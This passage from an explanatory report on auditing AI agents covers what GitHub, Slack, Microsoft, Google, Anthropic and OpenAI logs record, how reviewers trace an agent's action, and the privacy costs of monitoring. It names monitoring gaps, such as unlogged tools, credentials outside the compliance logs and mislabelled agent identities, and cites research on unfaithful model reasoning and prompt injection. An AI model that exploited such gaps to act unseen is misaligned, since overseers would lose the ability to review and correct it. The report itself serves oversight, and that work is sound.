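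An easy fix is for Dana to create a separate token for the agent and use it for nothing else. A reviewer can then search for the token's hash and find what the agent did with it, provided someone has recorded which token belongs to the agent. If Dana also uses the token for her own scripts, the reviewer can't tell from the log which actions were the agent's.

The same fields help a little with apps. GitHub distinguishes an app acting as its own installation from one acting on behalf of a user, so the reviewer of a Claude Tag pull request should at least be able to tell that Claude Tag didn't use any employee's permissions.

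None of these records include what Dana typed to the agent. GitHub states that its audit log covers agent activity on the GitHub website but not "client session data", such as prompts a user sends to Copilot locally. Some companies capture this data with custom hooks, small scripts that run at set points in an agent's work and can send events to the company's own logging service. In February, GitHub announced plans for fuller coverage of sessions in VS Code, a code editor, and in Copilot's command-line tool.

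### Who can read Slack's log, and what is in it

Slack offers audit logs only on its Enterprise plan. They appear in the organisation's security settings, where they can be filtered by date, acting user or event and exported. A program can also collect them, but only with a token from an owner of the organisation, not an administrator. On a cheaper plan, Dana's company would have no such log and would have to rely on the channel itself.

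Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* lists several hundred events, including logins, file downloads, new channels, people joining and leaving, app installations and changes to settings. Slack says the log covers a subset of possible events and that the published list is incomplete.

The audit log doesn't include message text, and posting an ordinary message doesn't appear to create an entry. The list has events for flagging a message, restoring one or forwarding one out of a private conversation, but none for sending one. The agent's replies in Dana's thread would therefore appear in the channel but not in the audit log. For a company that needs to monitor messages, Slack recommends e-discovery software, which collects messages for legal and compliance purposes, or data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information.

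### Slackbot's extra fields

Slackbot is Slack's built-in assistant. Suppose Dana asks it in a direct message to add the checkout figures to a canvas, Slack's kind of shared document. The entry would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "action": "canvas_edited",
  "actor": { "type": "user", "user": { "name": "Dana R" } },
  "acting_agent": "Slackbot",
  "agent_message": {
    "channel_id": "D0412XYZ789",
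    "message_ts": "1791282000.402900",
    "thread_ts": "1791280920.118200"
  }
}
```

Slack logs the edit as `canvas_edited`, the same action it would log if Dana had made the edit by hand. When Slackbot acts on a user's behalf, Slack adds `acting_agent`. It also adds `agent_message`, which uses a channel ID and timestamp to identify a message in the conversation behind the action. The documentation doesn't specify whether this message is Dana's request or Slackbot's reply, but either would lead the reviewer to the right thread.

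Slack's sample points to a direct message, so the reviewer knows exactly where the request is but may have no right to read it. An owner would then have to decide whether the matter justifies reading an employee's private messages.

Slack also logs an event, `slackbot_ai_canvas_approval_bypassed`, when Slackbot changes a canvas without going through the normal approval preview. The email log in Nian and colleagues' example lacked this sort of detail.

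When Slackbot uses tools outside Slack, Slack makes each call as the signed-in user, so the other service applies that user's permissions and presumably logs their name. Slack also allows fixed tokens that don't identify a user, but only for internal use and testing.

### Outside agents in Slack

An outside agent can reach Slack in two ways, and neither has an exact equivalent of Slackbot's fields.

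It can connect through Slack's MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for AI programs to call outside tools, and the programs that can connect include Claude Code and the code editor Cursor. Slack requires each one to use a registered app with a fixed ID, partly so that it can match requests to an app in its logs. The user authorises the app, which then works with a token for that user. If Dana used Claude Code to post in the team's channel, the entry might be:

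```
{
  "action": "mcp_slack_send_message_tool_called",
  "actor": { "type": "user", "user": { "name": "Dana R" } },
  "context": {
    "app": { "name": "Claude", "scopes": ["chat:write"] }
  }
}
```

Slack doesn't publish a sample of this event, so the `app` block here follows its general rule that events triggered through an app include one. The event's name alone shows that an AI app was involved. Slack has eleven such events, covering searches, reading channels and threads, sending messages, and work on canvases. It logs when an AI app sends a message for Dana, but it doesn't seem to log the messages she sends herself.

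The reviewer has a person, an app and a time, but nothing like `agent_message`. Dana typed her request into a program on her laptop, so there's no Slack message to point to. The documentation also shows no field for the agent's session ID, so the reviewer must find the session elsewhere.

The events may also lag behind what agents can do. Slack's MCP server now lets agents schedule messages, add emoji reactions, create channels and upload files, but none of the eleven events matches these tools. Creating a channel or uploading a file would probably still produce the usual log entry for that action, with the app named in it. A scheduled message or a reaction might not be logged at all. Slack warns that its list of events is incomplete, so an administrator would have to test each tool to be sure.

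An agent can also join Slack as an app with its own account, as Claude Tag does. Its entries resemble the one for Channel Spinner, and no documented field marks the app as an AI agent. An agent that decided to create a channel would leave the same kind of entry as a program that creates one every Monday.

Slack's audit log records agents built on Agentforce, a product of Slack's owner Salesforce, in somewhat more detail. It has separate events for when an agent is switched on, when its permissions change, and when a team member directs it to act in Slack.

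### Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra used to require a lookup to tell an agent from an ordinary identity. Microsoft has changed the audit log's format so that the entry itself can contain the answer. Suppose the company has an agent that handles requests for access, and it adds Tomas to the group that may read the data warehouse:

```
{
  "activityDisplayName": "Add member to group",
  "initiatedBy": {
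    "app": {
      "displayName": "Access Request Agent",
      "agentType": "agenticAppInstance",
      "blueprintId": "5b0f72c1-..."
    }
  },
  "targetResources": [
    { "displayName": "Tomas K", "agentType": "notAgentic" }
  ]
}
```

The `agentType` property can appear on the identity that started an operation, the one that performed it and the one it affected. It has these values, apart from a placeholder that Microsoft tells people not to use:

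| Value of `agentType` | What the identity is |
|---|---|
| `notAgentic` | An ordinary app, user or service principal |
| `agenticApp` | A blueprint, the template for a kind of agent |
| `agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal` | The blueprint's matching object in the company's directory |
| `agenticAppInstance` | An agent identity |
| `agentIDuser` | An agent's user account |

If an agent in the checkout team misbehaves, a reviewer can search for other agents with the same `blueprintId` and check whether they did the same thing.

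Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to read these logs, returns `agentIDuser` and `agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal` only if the request includes the header `Prefer: include-unknown-enum-members`. A script that omits it could fail to identify agents with user accounts, the agents a reviewer is most likely to mistake for people.

The property also depends on how somebody registered the agent. Microsoft defines `notAgentic` as a standard app, user or service principal, so an agent running on an ordinary service principal would presumably get that value however independently it works. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to the product's documentation, records Microsoft's advice that developers create agents from agent identity blueprints. It also records a notice that Microsoft would begin automatically moving older agents from Copilot Studio, its tool for building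 agents, to the new identities in September 2026. Agents from other vendors keep the registration the customer gave them.

Entra's audit log covers changes to the directory. It would show the agent adding Tomas to the group, but any query he then ran would be in the warehouse's log. Entra's log has no direct counterpart to GitHub's `user` field either, but it separates `initiatedBy` from `performedBy`, so an entry could in principle name a person as the initiator and an agent as the performer. If the agent appears in both places, the reviewer has to look elsewhere to find out who made the request.

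### Why agent sign-ins are in four logs

Entra records sign-ins separately from directory changes and keeps four sign-in logs. The first covers sign-ins that users make themselves, and the second covers sign-ins that a program makes on a user's behalf. The third covers service principals, and the fourth covers managed identities, which are program accounts whose credentials Microsoft manages.

Microsoft records agent sign-ins in its four existing sign-in logs rather than in a separate one. An agent can sign in with permissions that a user has delegated to it or with its own, and this determines which log records the sign-in. If Dana's agent reads her calendar with her permission, the sign-in is recorded with the user sign-ins. If it runs a nightly report under its own identity, the sign-in is recorded with those of service principals. The same agent could have entries in both on the same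 day.

A reviewer who opens only the service principal log, the natural place to look for a program, would miss the delegated work. Microsoft provides an "Is Agent" filter and an agent type filter, which use the same categories as the audit log.

When an agent works on a user's behalf, it exchanges the user's token for a new one that is valid for the service it needs to reach. The user remains the subject of the new token, so according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the company's access policies for the user apply to this traffic and its policies for agent identities don't. An agent could therefore still reach a sensitive system that the company has blocked its agents from using, if the user it is acting for has access.

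### What Microsoft 365 records

Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Word, Outlook and Teams, has an audit log of its own, which administrators search through a compliance product called Purview. When somebody uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant or an agent built with Microsoft's tools, Microsoft creates a record along these lines:

```
{
  "Operation": "CopilotInteraction",
  "UserId": "dana@example.com",
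  "AppHost": "Teams",
  "AgentName": "TicketHelper",
  "AgentId": "CopilotStudio.Declarative.8ad8...",
  "AccessedResources": [
    { "Action": "Read", "Name": "Checkout incidents.docx" }
  ],
  "Messages": [
    { "ID": "1791281160000", "isPrompt": true },
    { "ID": "1791281172000", "isPrompt": false }
  ]
}
```

`AccessedResources` is the most valuable part. It lists the files, emails and other items that the assistant used to answer. For each one, it records the kind of access, any sensitivity label and whether the attempt succeeded. If a policy blocked access to a file, the record can include the policy. `XPIADetected` marks a file in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection, meaning text planted there to give the AI instructions. That could give a reviewer a first clue to why an agent did something nobody requested.

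The prompts and replies appear only as ID numbers. A reviewer can tell that Dana asked something and that the agent answered from the incident document, but not what she asked. For agents made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft has a separate Purview tool that "attempts to retrieve" the text. On its page for Agent 365, a product for managing agents, Microsoft says the audit log captures prompts and responses. But the published fields suggest that the log holds references to the messages and that another tool has to fetch the text.

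Microsoft's standard audit service includes records for its own products. Records for other companies' AI applications cost extra, and Microsoft logs them only after the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing. If Dana's employer hasn't done this, the audit log may have no record of her work with a competitor's product, even though it records similar work with a Microsoft agent.

Since late 2025, Microsoft's log has also recorded when administrators deploy or update agents or change the settings that govern them (Microsoft, 2025). A reviewer may need these entries to find out who allowed an agent into the company. In *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, Asböck, an administrator, reports finding entries for agents he had blocked and for switching off third-party agents, but none for Microsoft's prebuilt agents or for agents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service,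 even when he had blocked them.

### Google Workspace for comparison

Google Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail and Google Docs, takes a simpler approach. In September 2025, Google (2025) added an event to Gmail's log for when its Gemini assistant reads mail for a user. With invented values, the main attributes would be:

```
Event: Message content accessed
Actor: dana@example.com
Client type: API
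Actor application name: Gemini
```

The reviewer can see that Gemini opened the message on Dana's behalf, which is better than an entry that shows only Dana. Microsoft's record is more specific because it can identify the individual agent.

Google also keeps a separate log of what people do with Gemini across Workspace, and this one is harder to interpret. *Gemini for Workspace log events* defines the actor as the user who performed the action, and the action as something "initiated or assisted by Gemini". Dana's address would be in the actor field whether she pressed a button and Gemini helped, or Gemini started something while she was doing other work.

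In a mid-2026 forum post, *Which action fields should be excluded when measuring human actions using Gemini*, a customer building a usage report wanted to count only what people had done. They suspected that several of the action labels came from background processing and asked other users to confirm which ones to exclude. The log may still distinguish human actions from background ones, but the customer evidently couldn't tell them apart from the labels.

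### What each log can answer

The table shows how far a reviewer can answer the first four of the reviewer's questions from each service's own records. GitHub's records include the commits, and Entra's include both the audit and sign-in logs. "Partly" means the reviewer gets a useful lead but needs another system to complete the answer.

| Records | What was the action? | Which agent and session? | Who asked? | Under what authority? |
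|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, Copilot cloud agent | Answered | Answered | Answered | Partly |
| GitHub, an outside app such as Claude Tag's | Answered | Partly: the app, no session | Unanswered | Partly |
| GitHub, an agent with a developer's token | Answered | Unanswered, unless the token is only for the agent | Unanswered: names the token's owner | Partly |
| Slack, Slackbot | Partly: no text | Answered, through the linked thread | Answered | Partly |
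| Slack, an outside agent through MCP | Partly: no text, some tools without an event | Partly: the app, no session | Partly: the user who authorised the app | Partly |
| Slack, an agent with its own app account | Partly: posts leave no entry | Partly: the app, no session | Unanswered | Answered: the app's permissions |
| Microsoft Entra | Partly: directory changes and sign-ins only | Partly: the identity, no session | Partly: only if a person is the initiator | Partly |
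| Microsoft 365, Copilot and Microsoft-built agents | Partly: files but no text | Partly: the agent and message IDs | Answered | Partly |
| Google Workspace, Gemini | Partly | Partly: Gemini, no session | Partly: the user, even if Gemini started it | Partly |

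## Session transcripts and telemetry

GitHub's log can show that an agent opened a pull request to raise a time limit, but not the warehouse figures that led the agent to do so. Every prompt and tool result passes through the agent's platform, so if the platform stores them, a reviewer can read the whole session. Whether it stores them depends on the product, the customer's plan and settings that somebody usually has to change before the session starts.

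### What a transcript adds

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes the format in which the company returns these records. With invented values, the warehouse query from the running example would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01Qx...",
  "name": "run_query",
  "input": "{\"sql\": \"SELECT avg(seconds) FROM checkout_calls\"}",
  "truncated": false
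}
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01Qx...",
  "is_error": false,
  "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "8.1" } ],
  "truncated": false
}
```

The first block is the tool call and the second is its result, and both have the same ID. The warehouse's log might contain the query, but probably not the answer, 8.1 seconds. If the agent had first misspelled the table's name, there would be an earlier pair of blocks with `is_error` set to true, but GitHub's log would not record that attempt.

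The transcript also contains the requests. In a Claude Tag session, each message from a person can have a `sent_by_user_id`, so Dana's question and Tomas's instruction would have different IDs. The field is empty when Anthropic can't attribute the message. The transcript includes text the agent read as well. If someone had hidden an instruction in the ticket, the transcript would contain the wording, while the ticket tracker's log would show at most that the agent opened the ticket.

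The transcript covers only the agent's side of events. For sessions on an employee's computer, Anthropic warns that the transcript does not show "what occurred on the device". Suppose an agent on Dana's laptop runs a clean-up script that deletes forty files and prints "done". The transcript will contain the command and the word "done", but not the deletions themselves.

The transcript also leaves out other people's work. If Tomas edits the pull request by hand before merging it and sets the limit to fifteen seconds, the transcript will still show ten. If the longer limit hides a real slowdown the following week, the evidence will be in the checkout service's monitoring.

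### Why the agent did it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and a reviewer who wants to know why an agent acted would want to read it. Anthropic's transcripts never include these "thinking blocks", only what Claude wrote in its reply, such as a remark that it will read the test file first. A marker also replaces the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, so the reviewer can't tell from the transcript whether one of them prompted the change. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus calls for developers to log traces of reasoning, and these transcripts fall short of that.

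A full record of the reasoning would help, but even a plausible explanation can leave out what changed a model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer in the prompt. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

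Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model's written reasoning is still worth monitoring, because on a hard enough task the model has to work through the steps in writing. The text is then more likely to reflect how the model reached its decision.

A reviewer can treat an agent's written reasoning like an employee's account of their own motives, and check it against the tool results. If the agent wrote that the service was slow just after a query returned 8.1 seconds, the explanation fits, but a line in the ticket saying "please just get this test green" may have influenced the choice more.

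### Recording on the vendor's servers

There are three common ways to capture a session. The vendor can record it on its own servers, the program on the user's machine can send telemetry, or the customer can attach hooks to the agent program. Vendor recording requires the least work from the customer, though its coverage can change quickly.

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can read and write files, browse the web and run scheduled tasks. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic's help page *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* said that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which customers' compliance staff use to retrieve records. The page told companies that needed audit trails for compliance not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

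Anthropic then extended the API to Cowork and to its coding agent, Claude Code, in a beta for Enterprise customers (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*). According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, full Cowork transcripts became generally available on 26 August 2026, but the audit log's export still had no Cowork events. A reviewer who checked only that export could conclude that nobody in the company used Cowork.

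The API now also covers Claude Tag, the Claude in Chrome browser extension, the Claude Science desktop app and Claude's add-ins for Microsoft and Google's office software. For sessions on an employee's machine, Anthropic records each request as it reaches its servers, so the company doesn't have to install anything. Anthropic lists these exclusions:

- Claude Code sessions that use a Claude Console API key, or that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry
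- Claude Code sessions in the cloud, including scheduled ones
- sessions on users' machines for which Anthropic has agreed to retain no data
- sessions on users' machines from products other than Cowork and Claude Code, if the customer has turned on settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law

The first exclusion probably matters most to an engineering team. If a developer signs in with a different credential, the API will have no transcript of the session, even if the program and laptop are the same.

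Only the account's Primary Owner can turn the Compliance API on or off, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. Until the API is on, Anthropic doesn't capture transcripts of sessions on employees' machines, and nobody can recover them later. Anthropic therefore recommends, in its training material for administrators, turning the API on before employees get access. Transcripts of cloud sessions, such as Claude Tag's, don't seem to depend on this setting.

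By default, the API cuts each tool input and each piece of tool output at 10,000 bytes. A reviewer can raise the limit to about a megabyte to see more of a long query result. The API never returns images or PDFs. The filter for a user's cloud sessions matches only sessions that the user owns, and an agent can own a Claude Tag session, so a search for Tomas's sessions would miss the one in Dana's channel.

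Anthropic keeps transcripts from users' machines for six years unless the customer sets another retention period. Claude Tag transcripts have no default retention period, but Anthropic deletes them when someone removes the channel from Claude Tag or deletes it in Slack. If Dana's team deletes its old channels next spring, it will lose the record of the timeout fix unless someone has exported it.

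### OpenAI's log files

OpenAI announced its Compliance Logs Platform on 11 December 2025, in an update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). It began with new logs for administrative changes, sign-ins and use of Codex. Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, now collects eight types:

| Log type | What it records |
|---|---|
| `AUTH_LOG` | Sign-ins, sign-outs and new tokens |
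| `APP_AUTH_LOG` | Users connecting and disconnecting apps |
| `APP_LOG` | Requests to connected apps, and the responses |
| `CODEX_LOG` | Codex prompts, responses, tool calls and access tokens |
| `CODEX_SECURITY_LOG` | Findings and settings of Codex's security scans |
| `AUDIT_LOG` | Changes to roles, invitations and workspace policies |
| `CUSTOM_AGENTS_LOG` | Changes to workspace agents, their runs and connector calls |
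| `CONVERSATION_MESSAGE` | Messages between users and ChatGPT |

For a workspace agent like Lena's, the most useful log type is `CUSTOM_AGENTS_LOG`. According to OpenAI's security overview, these logs cover the start and end of each run, failures, messages the agent wrote, and every read, write or deletion in its memory. They also include an event for "connector OAuth resolution". A reviewer might be able to use this event to determine whether the agent reached the warehouse through a service account or Lena's own login, since the label "agent-owned" doesn't specify which.

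OpenAI writes the events to immutable files that each cover about ten minutes. It says 99% of events reach a file within 30 minutes, which is fast enough for an investigation the same afternoon but too slow to stop an action in progress.

The platform delivers each event "at least once", so it may send the same event twice to reduce the risk of losing it. Each event has an `event_id` so that the receiving system can discard duplicates, which could otherwise make one pull request look like two.

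The platform keeps data for 30 days, so a company that connects its SIEM today can collect up to a month of past data but has to keep downloading new files. This is more forgiving than Anthropic's arrangement for local sessions. OpenAI offers the platform only on its Enterprise and Edu plans, though companies on the Business plan can also run workspace agents. A workspace owner or administrator has to create the key, and only an owner can give it access to conversation messages.

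### GitHub's session stream

In July 2026, GitHub started a preview of session streaming, which captures the local Copilot prompts that GitHub's audit log leaves out. According to GitHub, the stream includes prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot's cloud agent, its command-line tool and its versions for VS Code, Visual Studio, JetBrains and Eclipse. It covers only Copilot's clients, so the stream would not include sessions from an unrelated coding agent that uses Dana's token.

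The preview is for GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers that use "enterprise managed users" (accounts the company creates and controls) and for those whose data GitHub stores in a chosen region. A company whose engineers use their personal GitHub accounts generally can't join. An administrator has to enable the stream and choose a collector or SIEM to receive it. The company can also fetch records on request through a separate interface, but only from the past 48 hours, so it will have older sessions only if the stream was running at the time.

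Each record holds a single request or response of up to 1 MB. If the text is longer, GitHub trims it and sets the `truncated` field to true. Coding agents generally resend much of the conversation with every request, so the limit is most likely to affect the later part of a long session, which may well be where the agent made its change.

### Telemetry from the user's machine

Agent telemetry often uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending events from a program to a collector. The customer runs the collector and decides how long to keep the data. Cowork sends nothing until an administrator enters the collector's address, and sessions already running keep their old settings.

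Once the address is entered, current versions of the desktop app send only metadata by default, such as the name of each tool, how long it took and whether it succeeded. To add prompts, responses and tool inputs, the company has to set the `otlpContentCapture` policy on every employee's device. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* adds that Cowork sessions started on the web or in the mobile app never send content, regardless of the policy. Telemetry is available on the Team plan, but Cowork transcripts require Enterprise. A Team customer can therefore learn that an employee ran a Cowork session in a browser and which tools Claude used, but not what the employee asked for.

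Telemetry records something that Anthropic's transcript format lacks: whether the user approved each tool call, rejected it, or had existing permissions that allowed it automatically. If a company's policy requires a person to approve outgoing email, this record may be the only evidence that someone did. A shared `prompt.id` links everything Claude did in response to one prompt. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* mentions a user identifier that appears in both telemetry and the Compliance API, so a company can match records from the two.

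VS Code's telemetry handles sub-agents well. According to Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry*, it nests a sub-agent's work under the tool call that the parent agent used to start it. A reviewer can trace a change to the sub-agent that made it, and from there to the agent that delegated the task.

### Hooks in the agent program

Some products record little of a session themselves. The audit log in Cursor's Enterprise plan covers sign-ins, roles and settings, but Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* states that the log never includes prompts, agent output or generated code. Cursor recommends using hooks to record those, so a company gets only what its own scripts send.

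GitLab supplies ready-made hooks with its AI Governance Dashboard, which was in beta in October 2026. The command `glab govern setup` adds them to Claude Code. For Cursor and Codex, the command can instead install a background job that sends their sessions every 30 minutes. GitLab says the dashboard connects each agent to the developer behind it.

These agents run on developers' own machines, so somebody presumably has to run the command on each one. If a new engineer skips that step, the dashboard will look as if they had never used an agent. GitLab provides a second command to check that the setup works.

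GitLab 19.4 shows only GitLab's own agents by default, and the view of connected agents is planned for 19.5, according to a GitLab development note.

GitLab can record its own agents' sessions without hooks because they pass through a GitLab server called the AI Gateway. But GitLab's *Audit AI events* explains that storage is off by default, and an Owner or Security Manager has to turn it on for a group or project. A customer that runs its own gateway must also configure it to forward events, or the dashboard will record nothing. For some automated jobs, such as a security scan for flaws in business logic, GitLab keeps only metadata even when storage is on.

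### Employees' prompts, personal data and passwords

A company that captures more session data also learns more about its employees. People ask agents to rewrite a difficult email to their manager or explain a letter about sick pay, and engineers paste in passwords while troubleshooting. Anthropic states that credentials and personal data are not masked in its transcripts of local sessions. The API can't delete those sessions, so if a reviewer finds a password in one, the practical remedy is to change the password.

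Employees may not realise how much their employer can read. ChatGPT lets people lock a chat with a PIN, for example, but OpenAI includes messages from locked chats in the compliance logs.

Administrators can limit what they collect, mostly by leaving out whole categories. In Cowork's telemetry, a company can capture tool details without prompts, which records the files an agent changed but not the employee's request. Cowork sends email addresses and the paths of connected folders to the collector regardless of these settings, and a folder name such as "Redundancies 2027" can reveal a lot. Anthropic tells customers who are concerned about this data to filter it in their own systems. Error messages also need checking because they sometimes repeat part of the failed request.

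Some older versions of Claude Desktop send prompts and responses when the content setting isn't configured, so a company that leaves it alone may collect more than it expects. To prevent this, the administrator has to set it to an empty list.

Companies can also reduce the intrusion by limiting access and retention. OpenAI lets a company create a key for its sign-in or app logs alone, so someone investigating stolen accounts doesn't need access to everyone's conversations. Anthropic customers can shorten retention to 30 days, but the setting applies to the whole organisation, so a company that shortens it for its HR department also has less time to investigate its engineers' agents.

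Anthropic also offers an earlier check called "inference hooks", which sends each prompt to a server run by the customer or its security supplier before Claude can answer. The server then allows or blocks the prompt. A company could use this to stop prompts that contain passwords, but the server would have to read everyone's prompts.

Data-protection authorities addressed worker monitoring before AI agents became common. In its 2023 guidance *Employment practices and data protection: monitoring workers*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office tells employers to define their purpose, choose the least intrusive way to achieve it and explain the monitoring to staff. Employers must assess the impact in advance if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to workers. The regulator also warns that consent is rarely a suitable legal basis, because employees may not feel free to refuse.

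France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a company €40,000 in December 2024 over software that measured employees' idle time and took regular screenshots of their computers. One of its concerns was that the screenshots could capture private messages and passwords. Session transcripts can contain these too, although recording only what employees send to a work agent is easier to justify than taking screenshots.

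The least intrusive record that will suffice depends on what the company needs to find out. Tool details without prompts are probably enough to show which files an agent changed. But the company needs a user's exact words to tell whether they asked for a new ticket status or only a comment.

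## Reconstructing one action from several logs

Even when a company has the agent's transcript, GitHub's audit log and the warehouse's query log in one SIEM, a reviewer has to show which entries belong to the same task. This is easy if the entries share an identifier. If they don't, the reviewer has to match them by content or time, and others can dispute the match.

### From a warehouse query back to Slack

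Suppose the agent in Dana's channel is Claude Tag, and her company has the Enterprise plan and has turned on the Compliance API. On Wednesday, an alert tells a reviewer that the agent's service account has read a table it never used before. With invented names and values, the row in the warehouse's log looks like this:

```
{
  "query_id": "01b7-4e2c-90af",
  "time": "2026-10-06T10:10:21Z",
  "user": "CLAUDE_SERVICE",
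  "query_text": "SELECT avg(seconds) FROM checkout_calls"
}
```

The `query_id` identifies the query inside the warehouse. Other systems have this ID only if the warehouse returned it with the result and the agent's platform saved it. The account name shows that the company's agent ran the query but not which channel the request came from, because here the agent uses one account for every channel.

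The reviewer now needs the session. Claude Tag has no log that lists every task and who asked for it. It can export network events, but Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* calls the export "best effort" and warns that a request can go through without leaving an entry. An earlier version of the page described hourly files that left out Git and MCP traffic, so they would have had no entry for a warehouse that the agent reached through MCP.

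That leaves the Compliance API's list of sessions. According to Anthropic's *List remote sessions*, a reviewer can filter the list by user or creation time but not by latest activity. The user filter misses agent-owned sessions like this one, so the reviewer has to filter by creation time. But Anthropic says that Claude resumes a thread's session when somebody replies, generally for as long as people keep using the thread, so Tuesday's query could have come from a session that opened in August. The reviewer therefore has to list several months of sessions and keep those with a `created_at` before 10:10 and an `updated_at` after it.

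The reviewer then searches the remaining transcripts for a tool call containing the query's text. A long, unusual query will probably appear in only one session, but a short one like this might appear in several if other teams also ask about the checkout service. In that case, the reviewer would also have to compare times.

Timestamps in the transcript are slightly unreliable. Anthropic warns that neighbouring messages can have identical or out-of-order timestamps, and advises readers to keep the messages in the order the API returns them. The order matters here because it shows whether Tomas wrote his instruction before the agent ran the query.

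The last step is to find the Slack thread that started the session. Slack identifies a message by its channel and a timestamp such as `1791280931.204500`, which counts the seconds since the start of 1970. A reply also has the timestamp of the first message in its thread. A reviewer with the channel's ID and that first timestamp could open Dana's thread directly, but Anthropic documents neither as a field of the session. The session's list entry has a `started_by_user` field, which should identify Dana but can be empty. The field is always empty in the response that contains the transcript, so a reviewer who skips the list might conclude that nobody started the session.

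The transcript contains Dana's exact words, so the reviewer can search Slack for them. If someone has since deleted the message, the search will fail and the transcript will be better evidence than the thread. If Tomas deletes his 10:06 reply, Claude keeps the version it has already read. If he edits it, the transcript contains both versions, according to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*.

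Some requests never get a thread session. Each channel where Claude works at the top level also has its own session, which can answer quick questions directly and can last about a day. If the query came from that session, the transcript may contain requests from several people, and the reviewer has to read it to find the request that led to the query.

| Record | What links it to the next record | What the reviewer does without a shared identifier |
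|---|---|---|
| Warehouse's query log | Only the service account's name | Searches the transcripts for the text of the query |
| Session transcript | The session ID, which is also in the session list | Not needed |
| Entry in the session list | The ID of the person who started the session, but no thread timestamp | Searches Slack for the words in the transcript |
| Slack thread | Channel ID and thread timestamp, for anyone who needs to find it again | Relies on the transcript's copy if the message is gone |

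A reviewer who started from the pull request could have skipped most of this. Claude Tag's commits and pull requests link back to the Slack thread they came from, and the thread shows that the session began at about 10:02. A message that Claude posts in another channel has a similar link underneath. But the warehouse's log has no link to the pull request, and many queries never lead to one.

Copilot's work is easier to follow on GitHub because the audit event has an `agent_session_id` and the commit links to the session log. For other apps, the reviewer could try the more general `request_id`, which GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists as a field in its events. This ID would link one event to one tool call if the agent's platform had also stored it, but Anthropic's transcript format has no documented field for it.

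### Matching by time

On a plan without transcripts, the company might have only the time of each tool call and not its text. The reviewer would then look for any call within a window of *w* minutes around 10:10:21. The times may not match exactly, because the two systems' clocks may differ, and one system may log a query when it starts and the other when it ends.

If the agent's other tasks produce *r* warehouse requests a minute, the *w*-minute window will contain *rw* false candidates on average. If those requests arrive at random and independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no false candidates is e^(−*rw*).

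A reviewer who finds several candidates and can't tell them apart could pick one at random. With *N* false candidates, the chance of picking the right one is 1/(*N* + 1), which averages out to (1 − e^(−*rw*))/*rw*. With a one-minute window, a quiet account and a busy one give very different results:

| | Quiet account | Busy account |
|---|---|---|
| Other requests per minute (*r*) | 0.1 | 6 |
| Expected false candidates | 0.1 | 6 |
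| Chance of no false candidates | About 90% | About 0.25% |
| Chance that a random pick is right | About 95% | About 17% |

An account this busy is quite plausible in a large company. Sixty active threads that each send a query every ten minutes add up to six queries a minute.

Narrowing the window doesn't help much. At six requests a minute, the window would have to be about one second to restore a 90% chance of no false candidates, and few pairs of logs' timestamps agree that closely. The calculation also assumes that requests arrive at random, but scheduled tasks often start together on the hour. For a query at 09:00, the reviewer should use the request rate at that time of day, which could be far above the daily average.

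Reducing *r* works better. If the agent's record named the table as well as the time, and only one in sixty of the other queries read that table, *r* would fall from 6 to 0.1. Giving each channel its own service account also reduces *r*, because the reviewer then only has to consider that channel's requests.

### Identifiers that travel with a request

Engineers dealt with this problem in ordinary software long before AI agents. One click on a website can cause requests to dozens of internal services, and an engineer who wants to know why the page is slow has to find the requests that belong to that click. The usual solution is a trace identifier, a random ID that the first program creates and sends with each request. Every service that receives the ID records it and passes it on.

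The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, has a standard header for this purpose:

```
traceparent: 00-8f1c2a97d04be3556a1902c7e4f3b8d1-3b9d07e2c61a48f5-01
```

The first part is a version number, and the second is the trace ID, which stays the same across services. The third part identifies the operation that sent the request, so the receiving service can record its own work as a child of that operation. The last part shows whether the sender recorded the trace. If Dana's agent sent this header and the warehouse logged it, the reviewer could search for the trace ID and find the tool call and the query together, even if many other queries ran that minute.

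OpenTelemetry, a telemetry standard that several agent products use, can carry these IDs. Each recorded operation is a span, and the standard's "semantic conventions" define common names for spans and the details attached to them. Without common names, a reviewer checking agents from four vendors may have to write four different searches.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents are still changing. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists their status as "Development". In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository, and the old pages now carry only a notice titled *Moved*. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. Its publisher, TrueFoundry, sells software for running AI systems.

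Greptime (2026), a company that makes a database for telemetry, lists the changes in each version of OpenTelemetry's conventions. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 required the tool's name in the name of each tool-call span. OpenTelemetry told developers whose programs used version 1.36 or earlier not to switch versions by default, so that existing searches would keep working. As a result, two agents in the same company can report the same fact under different names, and a search for the newer name will miss the agent that uses the older one.

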